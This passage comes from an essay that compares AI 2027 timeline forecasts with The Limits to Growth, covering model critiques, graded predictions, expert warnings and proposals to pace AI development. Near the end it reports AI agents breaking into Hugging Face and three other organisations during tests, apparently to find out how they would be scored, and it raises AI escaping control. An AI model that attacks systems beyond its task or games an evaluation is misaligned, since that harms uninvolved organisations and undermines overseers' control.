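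The full model added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and shortened the wait by assuming that AI would help with AI research. A computer ran the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from the forecasters' ranges. Both men's median date was 2027.

Their second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each skill still missing. Lifland, for example, added three months for handling large programs and six for working without outside feedback. He got 2028 and Jurkovic got 2027, while professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch got 2032. FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, so the gap came mainly from the forecasters' differing estimates.

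Lifland and Jurkovic also gave overall forecasts that allowed for things outside the models, with medians of 2030 and 2028, both later than the year in the scenario's title. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case is valuable even if the case is unlikely. The title still made it easy to read the scenario as a prediction, as many had read the standard run in 1972. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers wrongly implied that its members had been confident about 2027.

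### The dispute over the growth curve

That June, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model's code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) showed that the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity after a fixed time, here 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date was still 2035. The 10% figure strongly affected the result, but the forecasters had given no range for it and little reason for choosing it.

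Titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fit about equally well, so the data could not be used to tell which was right, yet one curve projected an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Herrington had the same difficulty with World3, because its runs hardly differed before 2020.

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up research on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. In the second method, the forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the program instead used dates they had entered by judgment. Lifland answered that the curve had "informed" those dates. Bill Keepin had found a similar problem in IIASA's energy models, whose outputs repeated numbers the analysts had chosen. A graph that project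 members had shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and accepted several of its points. In May he had already moved his model's dates later, to 2029 by the first method and 2030 by the second. In December the forecasters replaced the model and reported a programming error in the old one. In their example, progress halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast because of AI, but the program made it 3.06 times as fast. The error changed the model's median date by about nine months.

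*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly defends the forecasters, on the grounds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. But the forecasters themselves later wrote of "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), they prefer to start from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until the company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20:

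5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028. However, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, based on a METR study, while a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave 4. The wait would be 44 months with the first figure and 13 months with the second. The new method is easier to follow, but the date still depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well.

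### Is a flawed model better than none?

The Sussex group made similar complaints about World3, in which a few guessed constants also determined the dates. The AI forecasters followed a better procedure, publishing their code and ranges of uncertainty with the forecast, so a physicist checking the model in their spare time could find serious faults within months. The full equations of World3 came out two years after *The Limits to Growth*. Lifland also distrusted his own model enough to forecast a later date than it gave, and he now thinks the later date is more accurate.

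Titotal argued that people should not base important decisions on such a model and should prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Some readers accepted the technical criticism but replied that doing nothing is also a bet, on slow AI progress. They also doubted that one plan can suit every date. Someone who expects human-level AI in three years should perhaps take a government job at once, while someone who expects it in thirty would do better to build expertise first, and a compromise might be poor preparation for either. Others answered that a formal model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson, who projected that Soviet output would overtake American output.

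The readers who defended acting on the model are right about small, reversible steps. A student who leaves university to work on AI safety can go back if progress is slow, so even a modest chance of early danger may justify leaving. Drastic measures that are hard to reverse, such as permanent emergency powers, would need far better evidence than a curve with an unexplained 10% in it. China's leaders used Song Jian's projections to support a measure of this kind.

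### Errors in both directions

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events in 2025 with their AI 2027 scenario and estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
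|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. When they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by subject, the average pace for 2025 was 75% and the median 84%. METR's time horizon had grown slightly faster than in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo also chose the measures and graded their own predictions, though they reported clear misses. For example, they had expected China's government to bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

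Other forecasters also overestimated AI progress in 2025. Survey respondents predicted a top SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that forecasters overshot, but that this gives them as a group little reason to change their views. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

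But experts have also badly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Institute wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a January prediction of METR's time horizon for the year looked too cautious by early March.

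An earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra went wrong mainly because it underestimated how fast algorithms improve. According to an assessment quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions*, Cotra assumed that they improved by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over three years, algorithms would become 2.2 times as efficient at the first rate and 27 times as efficient at the second.

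A minister who wanted to correct AI forecasts for bias would therefore not know which way to adjust them. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was about 2070. In 2022 it was 2027, and in January 2026 it was the end of 2030. He was right to change his mind as evidence came in, but such large changes are a reason to plan for a wide range of dates.

### Who issued the warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could sign it.

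The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on technological risks, organised a much more demanding statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the heads of the three companies did not. Requiring public buy-in is unusual among appeals by experts, because it would leave part of the decision to the public. The Club of Rome's executive committee set no such condition when it called for a new course for the world.

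In July 2026, AI industry employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can see systems the public cannot, and they may put their careers at risk by criticising their employer, though many also own shares in it. Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase in September. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that researchers at his own company had warned days earlier that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

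Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
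3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei knows far more about the most advanced AI systems than Aurelio Peccei knew about the world economy, but he also has much more money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible public share offering. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful may also attract investors. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, they may keep their lead, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. That gives companies a good reason to accept the plan, but it also justifies close outside scrutiny.

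None of the four groups had a public mandate. Like the Club of Rome, the companies did not need one to warn people, but they are also building the systems they warn about. Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how people use AI. The same principle applies at least as strongly to decisions about building it, which companies still largely make on their own.

### Doom-mongering, regulatory capture and present harms

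One criticism of AI warnings is that they are hype or doom-mongering. Amodei made a similar complaint about others in a January essay, writing that some earlier warnings used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criticism is fair when someone states a guess as a certainty, but it does not rebut a forecast that gives probabilities and reasons.

A second accusation is regulatory capture, meaning that companies seek rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small rival cannot. This is a reason to limit the rules to the most powerful systems and to have people who own no shares in the companies write them. But regulatory capture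 cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, give similar warnings.

Researchers who study AI's present effects object that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that regulators should concentrate on the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of fake media and the growing power of a few companies. Politicians have limited time, so one subject can crowd out another. However, outside inspections and mandatory accident reporting could help with both current harms and the risk of extinction.

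President Trump, whose elected government has the most power over American companies, also opposed Amodei's appeal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Axios reported that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" the industry. Alberto also reports that China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China down. But Trump did accept some safety measures in September, when he agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that included outside audits.

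Unlike Amodei, Trump has a mandate from voters, but most Americans may not have agreed with him on how fast to develop AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and people often favour caution in a poll without voting on it. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that only a small elite wants to slow AI down.

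People who warn about AI can now cite real incidents when critics call their warnings science fiction. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test would score them. Hugging Face was the victim, though Outlook India called the incident a joint project of the two companies and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an experiment. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

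These incidents show that AI agents can cause harm nobody asked for, and that leading companies can fail to contain them. They are weaker evidence of a danger to humanity, since nobody was hurt and, by Amodei's account, the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability for this forecast.

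### Where the comparison with 1972 fails

AI forecasters often name events only a year or two away, whereas the MIT team's most important claims concerned the following century. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace human programmers in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* expects this prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. Readers will be able to check some of these claims while the forecasters are still in their posts. But the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. If governments slow them down, its dates will be as hard to test as the MIT team's standard run would have been if the world had stopped growing.

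Researchers can also experiment on AI systems by giving the same system a task a hundred times, changing one instruction and reading the messages its agents send each other. The MIT team could not rerun the world's history. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying the 2023 models to learning human psychology from bacteria. The same doubt applies to current systems, since a future one may behave differently once it is able to escape control.

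AI companies can act on their own warnings, whereas Peccei and the Club of Rome could not stop the growth of the world economy. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Musk, who also runs an AI company, supported Amodei but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would do little to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a company's internal testing.

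A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore called in November for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may take over its own development, and govern the general pace. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. If legislators adopted such laws, the limits would have an elected body's mandate, and voters could hold someone responsible for setting them too high or too low.
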